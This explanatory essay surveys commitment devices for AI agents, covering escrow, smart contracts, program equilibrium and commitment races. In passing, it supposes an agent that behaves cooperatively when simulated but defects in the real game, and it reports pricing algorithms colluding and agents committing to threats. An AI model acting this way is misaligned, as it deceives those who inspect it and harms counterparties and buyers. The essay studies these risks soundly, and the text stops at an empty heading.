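# Commitment devices for AI agents as a remedy for failed bargaining

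## Why agents that would gain from a deal can fail to make one

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks for a person or firm, such as comparing products or buying goods online. Many of these tasks involve other people's agents. A buyer's agent may need to settle a price with a seller's agent, or two companies' agents may need to divide up a joint project. Some of these talks will end in a bargaining failure, an outcome worse for every party than some agreement they could have made.

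When agents fail to make a deal that would benefit them both, the reason is often that neither can be sure the other will keep its word. Human societies address this problem with commitment devices, which are mechanisms that enforce commitments. Examples include legal contracts and escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) proposed commitment devices for AI agents in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. How much these devices could help depends on why bargains fail, and most of the theory on that question comes from economists and political scientists writing about merchants and states.

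### Commitments, threats and equilibrium

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as a party binding itself to a course of action, so that backing out becomes impossible or costly. The commitment is credible if the other parties believe that party will follow through. A firm that secretly signs away its right to cancel an order has made a commitment, but it isn't credible to a supplier who doesn't know about it, so the supplier will bargain exactly as before.

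Many useful commitments are conditional, meaning that their content depends on what the other party does or has committed to, as in "I will ship the goods if you pay." Threats are conditional too: one party commits, or claims to have committed, to hurting the other unless it gives in. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off as well, so the other side has reason to doubt it. A device that makes promises believable can therefore also make threats believable. Leskelä makes this point in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, drawing on the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining.

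Game theorists describe such situations as games. A game has players, a set of strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. If everyone drives on the left, nobody gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good result. The players might all be better off if they changed together, but none has a reason to change first.

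### Why rational parties end up in costly fights

War is the classic test case because it is so wasteful. Suppose two states want the same territory, worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each. War is then worth 40 to each side on average, while an even split is worth 50. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what could keep rational leaders from finding such a settlement when both sides know in advance that fighting is destructive. Many familiar explanations, such as the absence of a world government or the hope of gains that outweigh the losses, do not answer this question. The two explanations he found convincing are that the parties have private information they have reasons to misrepresent, and that they are unable to commit to a deal.

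Private information can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose a job costs the seller 30, and the seller knows only that the buyer values it at either 60 or 35, with equal odds. The seller can name one price. A price of 35 is sure to sell and brings a profit of 5. A price just under 60 sells half the time, for an average profit of almost 15, so the seller asks for the higher price. A buyer who values the job at 35 then walks away, although a deal would have left 5 to share. Asking the buyer does not help, because a buyer who values the job at 60 would also claim to value it at 35. *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts* (Schmitz, 2001) describes a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that when only the buyer knows the good's value and only the seller knows its cost, in general no bargaining procedure that both would enter voluntarily can ensure trade whenever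 the value exceeds the cost.

Fearon's historical example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan's leaders had a better idea of their army's strength than the Russians did, and they might have won concessions if they could have conveyed it. But the Russians had no reason to believe a mere claim of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

Two agents that cannot commit to a deal can fail to make one even when neither has private information. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would both rather leave each other alone than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not solve the problem, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other is killed and cannot retaliate.

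The territory worth 100 illustrates the same point. Suppose whichever state attacks first has a 70 per cent chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth 60 to either side (70 less the cost of 10), so each would need at least 60 to leave the other in peace, and there is only 100 to divide. An even split is still better for both than a war in which they attack at once, but they cannot trust each other to stick to it. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had been this extreme in practice, even in July 1914, and thought that preventive wars were more common.

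In a preventive war, a declining state attacks because a rising rival cannot commit to going easy on it later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculated how large the shift in power must be to cause such a war. In Powell's model, war destroys a fraction *d* of the disputed territory's value, and the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If the states put enough weight on the future, the declining state fights whenever Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. For example, if war destroys a fifth of the value, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

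Powell also rejected the explanation, which Fearon had left open, that bargaining can fail because some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. The parties could always avoid fighting by drawing lots, with odds that match each side's chance of winning the war. But the loser may refuse to honour the draw, so the obstacle is again an inability to commit.

Parties that can commit may still fail to reach a deal if they lock in incompatible demands. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives the example of one AI agent that demands 50 per cent of a resource while another demands 70. Powell gave little weight to coordination failures in general, arguing that it is unclear why rational parties would settle on a wasteful equilibrium when a peaceful one is available. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), treats these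 failures as a separate cause of conflict, because rational parties may not know what the other will do. Each may have to fix its demand while guessing at the other's. This uncertainty seems the more realistic assumption for agents that have never met.

The right remedy depends on which of these causes made the bargaining fail. A device that enforces promises would let the gunslingers put their guns away. By itself, it would not show a seller what a job is worth to the buyer, and it could make incompatible demands harder to withdraw.

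### A job worth 60

A trade that would benefit both sides can fail when the seller's agent cannot commit to doing the job after it is paid. Suppose a job is worth 60 to the person the buyer's agent serves, costs the seller's agent 30 to do, and is priced at 40. If the deal goes through, the buyer's side gains 20 and the seller gains 10, for a total surplus of 30. But if the buyer pays first, the seller would end up with 10 if it did the job and 40 if it didn't. A buyer that foresees this will not pay, so there is no deal and the two sides forgo the surplus.

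Some time always passes between one side's performance and the other's, so at least one party gets a chance to renege. In *The fundamental problem of exchange*, Greif (2000) calls this a one-sided prisoner's dilemma and argues that every economy has to find some way around it.

The problem remains if the order is reversed and the seller works first. If there is no enforceable contract and the work is useless to anyone else, the buyer can wait until the seller has spent the 30 and then offer 5, which the seller does better to accept than refuse. Even if they split the 60 equally, the seller only breaks even and had no reason to start. Economists call this the hold-up problem. *The Hold-up Problem* (Che and Sákovics, 2006) says it arises when a trading partner can seize part of the return on an investment that is specific to the relationship. As a result, people usually invest too little.

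Escrow makes the deal possible again. The buyer's agent deposits 40 with a third party that both sides trust, and the third party pays the seller only after the seller has done the job. The seller now gains 10 by doing the job and nothing by failing to, so it does the job. The buyer expects this, so it is willing to deposit the money, and it cannot take the money back afterwards to force the price down. The buyer again gains 20 and the seller 10. Since the total surplus is 30, both could still come out ahead after paying any escrow fee below that, though they might have to adjust the price.

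This assumes that the third party can tell whether the seller has done the job. Schmitz distinguishes between what the two parties can observe and what they can prove to a court, and much of the economics of contracts deals with work whose quality they can observe but not prove. An escrow service can easily check that a report arrived, but judging whether its advice was good is harder.

The Economics Network's *Case 3* describes a classroom experiment in which players of a hold-up game acted much as the theory predicts. The theory does less well for trust games, which have the same pay-first structure as Greif's dilemma, so the prediction that no buyer would ever pay first is probably too pessimistic about people.

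### The prisoner's dilemma

In the pay-first example only the seller can cheat, but in the prisoner's dilemma both sides can. Two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets one point more by defecting whatever B does, so in game theory terms defecting dominates cooperating. The same is true for B. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Games in which each party gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect, are called social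 dilemmas.

Talking beforehand doesn't help, because a promise alone leaves the payoffs unchanged. It also doesn't help if only A makes a binding commitment to cooperate unconditionally, because B then defects and collects 3. A needs either a commitment conditional on B's cooperation or a rule that changes both agents' payoffs.

One such rule requires a player who defects while the other cooperates to pay the cooperator 2. With reliable enforcement, the payoffs become the following.

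| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation dominates. The rule only transfers payoffs between the players, and if both follow their interests, no one has to pay. Any payment above 1 would work, because a player would otherwise gain only 1 by defecting. Enforcement is the hard part, because a lone defector who can refuse to pay keeps the full 3, which restores the original dilemma.

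*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large language models, the systems behind most current AI agents, on this game with the same payoffs and on three other social dilemmas. When the models played a single round without a mechanism to support cooperation, they defected throughout. Designers of AI agents should not count on whatever goodwill softens these problems among people.

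### How AI agents differ from human bargainers

Human traders often manage without enforcement because they care about their reputations. In the job example, a seller who always delivers earns 10 on every job, and one who cheats earns 40 once. If buyers never return to a seller who cheated, a seller who expects more than four jobs on average, including the current one, earns more by delivering.

That calculation fails if the cheat can come back under another name. Hammond and colleagues point out that people who deploy AI agents can easily create or destroy them remotely, and they expect people and other agents to trust such agents little by default. A user could let an agent take the 40, delete it, and start a new one with a clean record. Chan and colleagues also warn of Sybil attacks, in which one person sets up many fake identities to undermine a network. A dishonest seller could use these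 identities to write itself good reviews.

Even without fraud, copying makes an agent's track record less informative. Two running copies of the same model can serve different users and behave differently, so the honesty of one is limited evidence about the other. Binding an agent also does not necessarily bind its user. Chan and colleagues note that if a commitment is a change to the agent's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the user can escape it by shutting the agent down. The agent is not a legal entity, so the law offers no direct recourse against it. According to Hammond and colleagues, unique identifiers for agents would help because reputation systems like those of online marketplaces could build on them.

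AI agents might be easier to trust than people in some respects. Nobody can read a human negotiator's intentions, but another agent could in principle read an AI agent's code, or run it on test cases before dealing with it. The theory of program equilibrium starts from this possibility. An AI agent could also bind itself to erase confidential information after a negotiation, which no person can reliably do.

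Inspection might even reduce the problem of private information. Clifton suggests that agents could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only the information needed to reach a bargain. DiGiovanni and Clifton formally model such agents in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. If each agent can reveal its private information on condition that the other commits to a particular agreement, an efficient equilibrium always exists, though the agents are not guaranteed to find it.

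Mutual transparency is still mostly theory, and in 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that it had yet to find practical applications. Progress may be slow. Leskelä argues that developers have made AI systems more capable mainly by training them in larger and more complex environments, without much insight into how the resulting systems work, and that such systems may remain as opaque to one another as human brains are. An agent that can read all of another's code may still be unable to predict what the other will do. It also needs assurance that the code it has read is the code the other side will run.

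## The case for giving AI agents commitment devices

### Why training agents well is not enough

Most work on making AI agents safe and useful changes the agents themselves, for instance by training them to follow instructions. Chan and colleagues argue that this leaves open how agents from different makers will deal with one another. They propose agent infrastructure, which consists of technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents interact with others. They compare it to road safety, where driver training is useful but drivers also need traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras.

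The argument is especially strong for commitments. A developer might train a seller's agent never to take a buyer's money without doing the job, but the buyer's agent can't see that training, and a dishonest agent would describe itself in the same words. If the payment is held in escrow until the job is done, the buyer doesn't need to know whether the seller is honest.

Chan and colleagues have two main uses in mind. One is paying for projects that benefit many parties, through what economists call assurance contracts. Suppose ten firms would each gain 15 from a shared tool that costs 100 to build. The tool is worth 150 in total, but no firm would pay 100 for it alone, and each would rather let the others pay. In an assurance contract, each firm's agent pledges 10, and the contract collects the money only if the pledges reach 100. A firm whose agent pledges either comes out 5 ahead or pays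 nothing, and if any agent holds back, the project doesn't go ahead. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works on this principle. The arrangement is weaker if more firms would benefit than are needed to reach the target. With an eleventh firm, any one of them could hold back and still use the tool for free if the other ten pledged.

The other use is mutual restraint. Agents could agree to avoid a risky activity as long as the others do the same, even if each would gain by going ahead. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI development, where competition probably leads companies to invest too little in safety. Future agents that build AI systems or run AI companies could commit not to exceed certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards, if their rivals make the same commitment. This would be much harder to enforce than a pledge of money on a crowdfunding site, which only has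 to count pledges, because somebody would have to find out whether a rival had secretly trained a more capable system.

Chan and colleagues expect software devices to be more fruitful than legal ones in the short term. Legal contracts rely on threats of action in the physical world, and public promises rely on social norms. A user can describe these threats and norms to an agent, but it is unclear how reliably the agent will respond, since language models still sometimes fail to follow instructions. This objection seems weaker when a company is legally responsible for its agent's contracts, because the threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to choose a reliable agent. Chan and colleagues propose infrastructure called identity binding, which would help establish that responsibility by linking an agent to a person or company. The link could provide evidence that the agent entered a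 contract on that party's behalf. They leave open when the law should enforce commitments between agents.

### How a smart contract works

The main software device they discuss is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that automatically carries out agreed transfers when its conditions are met. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so no single party can easily rewrite it.

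For the job that is worth 60 to the buyer and priced at 40, the two agents agree on terms, and one of them writes these as a program. The program holds 40 from the buyer, pays it to the seller if the work arrives by Friday, and otherwise returns it. The agent that wrote the program puts it on the blockchain, where the other can read the code and check that it matches the deal. The buyer's agent then transfers 40 to the program and can get the money back only if the work doesn't arrive by Friday. Chan and colleagues point out that two people could use the same procedure, so the basic technology doesn't necessarily need changes for AI agents.

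A smart contract could also enforce the rule that a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma must pay the other player 2. Each agent would deposit 2 before playing, so a defector could not refuse to pay.

The weak point is the condition that triggers the payment, because the program can use only what is on the ledger and what some outside source feeds into it. The ledger records the delivery of a digital token, for example, but not whether a seller has repainted a building as promised. Chan and colleagues conclude that smart contracts can't be used where the terms depend on facts off the ledger that no reliable digital source reports. The agents could appoint an inspector, but the program would act on the inspector's report even if it was false, so the two sides would again have to trust a third party.

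An early proposal, *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023), argued that research on cooperation between AI systems often assumes a trusted central mediator, and called for more work on cryptographic devices that no single party controls. Much of the paper, however, is about how such devices fail. On a blockchain, whoever decides the order in which transactions take effect can see them in advance. Suppose an asset sells for 100 and a trader's agent has committed to buying it at any price up to 105. Whoever orders the transactions can front-run the agent by buying the asset first and selling it to the agent for close to 105.

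Users also need assurance that a commitment will run as written. Cryptographic proofs can show that a computation ran correctly, but Sun and colleagues report that such proofs slowed a neural network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by a factor of 10 to 20. Watching for cheating and penalising it afterwards takes less computation, but it fails when a single act of cheating earns more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention a $20 million loss from an exploit of lopsided payoffs.

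### Who would build the devices, and what could go wrong

Chan and colleagues expect companies to build commitment devices because people will pay for help in making deals, as they already do with escrow. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan adds that agents are more valuable to their users if they can deal with other agents. Besides smart contracts, Chan mentions staking, in which an agent puts up assets that it will lose if it breaks its promise. Adoption may still be slow for devices that depend on blockchains, because blockchains support few kinds of transaction and scandals have damaged consumers' trust.

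The market incentive to build commitment devices is probably weaker when their purpose is mutual restraint. Chan observes that users are less likely to choose an agent because it reduces risks to society at large, so companies have less reason to build infrastructure against those risks. This seems to apply to a device that held AI developers to safety limits, which makes it a better candidate for public funding or regulation than escrow.

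Chan and colleagues concede that a commitment device is useful only if people use it, and that users may find ways around it. For example, a user can escape a commitment built into an agent's weights by shutting the agent down, but this doesn't work with a deposit, because the money stays in escrow. They also warn that an agent that misunderstands its user could commit money to a project the user doesn't support, and that better cooperation between agents could harm outsiders. They propose rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, as a general remedy for mistakes. But if one side can roll back a commitment whenever it likes, the other side has no reason to rely on it. Safeguards for commitments therefore have to apply before the agent commits, for example as a spending limit or a rule that the user must approve large deals.

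Chan and colleagues cite Fearon and Powell on why bargains fail, but they don't mention program equilibrium or commitment races, in which each side tries to lock in its demands first, when they discuss commitment devices. Program equilibrium provides a more exact argument for their proposal, because it shows what agents could achieve if their commitments could depend on each other's.

### Programs that read each other

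In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) analysed games in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the other's text before it acts. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no player gains by submitting a different program. For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

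With the payoffs used earlier, two copies of this program cooperate and earn 2 each. If A submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so B's program defects, and A gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. The same holds for B, so neither has a reason to switch programs.

Each player's program is a conditional commitment that the other player can check by reading it. Tennenholtz assumes that the programs the players submit are the ones that run. A commitment device could guarantee this. Code on a blockchain is public and hard to alter, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) lists smart contracts among the things that games between programs could model.

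Exact matching is too brittle for agents whose designers have never spoken to each other. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that one extra space breaks it. Writing the same rule in reverse order, as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", also breaks it. Two designers who both intend to cooperate could end up with programs that defect against each other because of such harmless differences.

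### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program will do, however that program is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) studies programs that search for mathematical proofs about each other. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. A program that always defects can't exploit FairBot, because there is no valid proof that it will cooperate.

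Two FairBots can each work out what the other will do without going in circles, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a statement P is provable, then P is true. By the theorem, the system can then prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so each would cooperate and P would be true. The system can prove this from the text of the two programs alone. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P, so both FairBots find their proofs and cooperate.

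This version of FairBot is not quite a real program, because no procedure can determine in every case whether a proof exists. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for agents with limited memory and speed. FairBots that check only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. Barasz and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had yet proved bounded versions of their own results.

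Neural networks are a bigger obstacle. Most current AI agents run on large ones, and Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about their output. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose writing agents' strategies as readable source code and using language models to interpret it. This is more practical, but less reliable than a valid proof, because a language model can misread a program.

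### Cooperation by simulation

Another approach is to run the other program and copy what it does. If both programs start by running each other, though, neither will ever finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple fix. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

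When two of these programs meet, A's program may simulate B's, which may simulate A's, and so on until one of them cooperates without running another simulation. Each program in the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

Whether a player could gain by submitting something else depends on ε. Suppose B uses Oesterheld's program and A submits one that cooperates with probability *p*. B's program then cooperates with probability *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*. In this dilemma a player gets 1, plus 2 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. A's average payoff is therefore

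1 + 2*q* − *p* = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*.

If ε is below one half, A's expected payoff rises with *p*, so A does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. If ε is above one half, A does best by always defecting, which earns 1 + 2ε, which is more than 2. At exactly one half, A gets 2 whatever it does. So the program sustains cooperation for any ε above zero and up to one half. This upper limit depends on the payoffs. It is two thirds in Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, where mutual cooperation pays 3 and a lone defector gets 4.

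A small ε leaves less for a defector to exploit but makes the program slower. With ε at 0.01, an opponent that always defects averages only 1.02. But two copies of the program then run an average of (1 − ε)/ε, or 99, nested simulations before deciding, compared with one when ε is 0.5.

Oesterheld also proved that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other, whereas the exact-match program defects against both. This is encouraging for agents whose designers have not agreed on a method. But simulation requires access to the other agent, and Sun and colleagues caution that not everyone will tolerate such access. Simulation also relies on an agent behaving the same way in a simulation as in the real game. An agent that could tell the difference could cooperate when simulated and then defect in the real game for a payoff of 3.

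With more than two players, the simulations may never end. In a three-player game, a program that simulates both opponents starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, which is more than one if ε is below one half, and each of those may start more. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that determines how deep the simulations go.

### Many stable outcomes

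Tennenholtz also proved that the payoffs players can get in a program equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational, a kind of result game theorists call a folk theorem. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of the players' strategies produces them, with each player free to randomize. They are individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure when the others try to minimize its payoff. To reach such an outcome, all the players submit the same program, which plays the chosen strategies if the texts match and punishes any player whose text differs.

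In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives both players more than this, so it can be an equilibrium, but so can mutual defection and lopsided deals. Oesterheld gives Filan the example of a player who always cooperates with one who cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs used here, the constant cooperator averages 1.2 and the other player 2.4. The constant cooperator accepts this because submitting a different program would bring at most 1.

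Similarly, if the buyer's and seller's agents could commit through such programs, any price from 30 to 60 for the job could be stable, and the theory doesn't predict which one they would choose.

Agents that can read each other's programs can still make incompatible demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their users. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, and the second slot reverses these values. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and both get nothing if they don't meet. If each user thinks the other will probably submit a program that gives way to a firm demand, each submits a program that insists on their own favourite slot regardless of the other program's contents, and the meeting never happens.

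Even when agents agree, the terms may be very unequal. Sun and colleagues cite research in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from coordination. A marketplace could make agreement easier by publishing a standard contract, which would also give designers a common text to match. But the marketplace would then strongly influence how buyers and sellers divide the gains.

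### Who is funding the work

Research funders have started to take up these ideas. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, has a programme called Scaling Trust. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the programme's thesis is that infrastructure that lets agents make contracts securely, at scale and without intermediaries can preserve pluralism and make new forms of coordination possible.

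The foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation in AI, announced a fund of up to $10 million on 11 June 2026 with ARIA, Google DeepMind and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered grants of up to $1 million each for research on the risks of large populations of interacting agents. One of the four research areas includes stress-testing the protocols that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment. The partners planned to notify applicants in autumn 2026.

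Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, set out the research agenda in *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Schmidt Sciences wants ways to make credible commitments without third-party enforcement, either through cryptography or by delegating to sub-agents whose code others can check (citing Tennenholtz). It is especially interested in mutually conditional commitments and in ways to limit or revoke an agent's authority, and it also wants defences against threats and malicious delegates. The agenda focuses on strengthening protocols already in use, because these are spreading quickly and will be hard to replace. It excludes studies of simple games unless the researchers have a credible way to extend the results to advanced agents in realistic settings.

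## The case that the power to commit can make conflict worse

Agents that can read each other's programs can reach many stable deals, including very lopsided ones. Each agent wants the deal that favours it, and one way to get it is to commit first. *Conditional Recall* (2025) credits Schelling with showing that a party can gain by limiting its own options. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. But both drivers may throw out their wheels at the same moment, and then they crash because neither can swerve.

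### A race to commit

Suppose two agents have to divide 100 units, and each can either stay flexible or lock itself into demanding 60. Two flexible agents split the units evenly. If only one agent commits, the other does best to accept the remaining 40. If both commit, their demands add up to 120, so they reach no deal and get nothing.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
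| **A commits to 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Neither agent can see the other's choice before making its own. If the other commits with probability *p*, committing earns 60(1 − *p*) on average and staying flexible earns 50 − 10*p*, so committing is better when *p* is below 0.2. In some equilibria one agent always commits and the other never does, but two agents in identical positions have no obvious way to decide which of them commits. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each commits with probability 0.2. Both then commit, and end up in conflict, 4 per cent of the time, and each expects 48 units instead of the 50 it would get if neither could commit.

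That loss is small, but it grows quickly with the size of the demand. If the agents can commit to demanding 80, both commit 36 per cent of the time, and each expects only 32. The calculation also assumes that each agent knows how likely the other is to commit. If both agents in the original example wrongly put that chance at 10 per cent, both commit and get nothing.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this pressure could lead AI systems to commit before they have thought enough. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and it will usually give in to credible threats itself unless it has a reputation to protect. It therefore gains by committing before it learns what its rival has committed to. All the agents would do better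 if they all thought for longer, but each has a reason to stop thinking early.

Well-intentioned commitments can still lead to conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying by different rules of fair division. For example, suppose B can use at most 50 of the 100 units. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, so each gets 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A commits to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B to the Nash rule, each will see the other as a bully and fight.

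Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo doubts this is very reassuring, because an AI might make a devastating commitment just by changing its code. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races are a big problem and described the post's claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held".

A reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), disputes the time pressure, arguing that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that refuses to look at its rival's commitments can take as long as it likes over its own. It also proposes graduated penalties. Each side destroys anything the other takes beyond the share left for it, then destroys a further half unit of the other's share for every unit by which its own final share falls short of its demand. Two sides that each demand 51 per cent of a pie then end up with 47 per cent each. Under the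 same rule, two agents that each demand 60 units would get 20 each instead of nothing.

In the 100-unit example, though, this makes both agents worse off. A collision that leaves each agent with 20 units deters them less, so in the symmetric equilibrium each commits a third of the time and expects about 46.7 units, down from 48. A remedy that makes collisions less harmful must also stop the agents from demanding more in response. The essay's author later conceded a possibly fatal flaw in the argument about time. An agent that thinks carefully may still find it worthwhile to yield to a rival that committed without thinking, which lets the rival win.

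### Threats, mistakes and collusion

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to commit "dual-use". Ransomware, for instance, becomes more effective if the hacker can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. An escrow service that checked only whether the data had come back would enforce the hacker's promise as well as it would a seller's promise to deliver. Hammond and colleagues also warn that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more frequent if threats could depend on complicated demands. Transparency between agents has a similar drawback. Lin and colleagues cite 2023 work by Vojtěch Kovařík and others in which letting agents simulate each other could support cooperation but could also lower welfare by enabling new threats.

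Commitments also make mistakes harder to correct. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack disabled the country's leaders. The threat was credible because the retaliation would have been nearly impossible to call off, which would also have made a false alarm catastrophic. Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to AI agents. Keeping a person in charge does not fully solve the problem. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

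Their recommendations lean towards restricting the power to commit. They want rules on where agents may make commitments and of what kind, and research on agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. They also favour reputation systems and shared norms, which may do more to help cooperation than coercion, because an agent can build a reputation for carrying out threats only if it bears the losses from doing so and escapes punishment afterwards. This preference seems sound for everyday trade, although reputation has drawbacks too. *Conditional Recall* cites work by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul in which reputations sustain wasteful delays in bargaining.

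A commitment that both parties welcome can still harm other people. If two sellers competed for the job that is worth 60 to a buyer and costs a seller 30, they would undercut each other until the price was close to 30. Both would prefer to charge nearly 60, but each would gain by slightly undercutting the other. This prisoner's dilemma keeps the price low for the buyer. A device that enforced "I will charge 60 if you do" would solve the sellers' dilemma at the buyer's expense.

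Pricing software may already be able to collude without commitment devices. Hammond and colleagues describe a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent across all non-monopoly markets. Commitment devices would make it even easier for sellers to sustain such prices, though regulators would find a price-fixing contract on a public blockchain more easily than collusion that two algorithms had learned.

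### Why conditional commitments may not be enough

Making commitments conditional might not prevent a race to commit. An agent could commit to demanding 60 per cent unless it finds that the other agent has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni gives two reasons why this might fail in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, which sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs. First, if verification takes time, both AIs can lock in a demand for 60 per cent before either learns what the other has done. Second, an agent known to back down invites higher demands.

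DiGiovanni explains this second problem in *Taboo "equilibrium"* with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob could avoid a clash by reading Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice then has a reason to make her program demand more from anyone who looks first, because looking suggests a willingness to give way. Without looking, Bob could instead commit to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands conflict, but Alice's program could demand more from such programs too. Bob may therefore prefer to commit blindly to a firm demand and accept some risk of conflict. In the 100-unit example, a rival that knows an agent always backs down after a collision will take 60, just as it would against a flexible agent.

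For this reason DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, published in June 2026, doesn't assume that agents reach an equilibrium. In the first of the model's two phases, each agent can commit to part or all of a bargaining program, for example by ruling out any share below 50 per cent. It can also spend time thinking, or open and close the channels through which it would learn of the other's commitments. The second phase begins once each agent knows which program the other has committed to. The programs then make their demands and, if these are incompatible, carry out whatever each agent had planned for that case.

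An agent that deliberately avoids learning what the other will do may easily guess wrong, so the two agents' strategies may not form an equilibrium. One objection is that capable agents could learn from each other's past behaviour. DiGiovanni replies that the earlier dealings may have had much lower stakes, and the other agent has probably revised its beliefs since then. This reply is convincing for a rare confrontation between powerful AIs, but less so for shopping agents that make thousands of similar deals. The model also leaves out reputation, private information and partly credible promises, all of which matter in ordinary markets.

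### Making failure cheaper without raising demands

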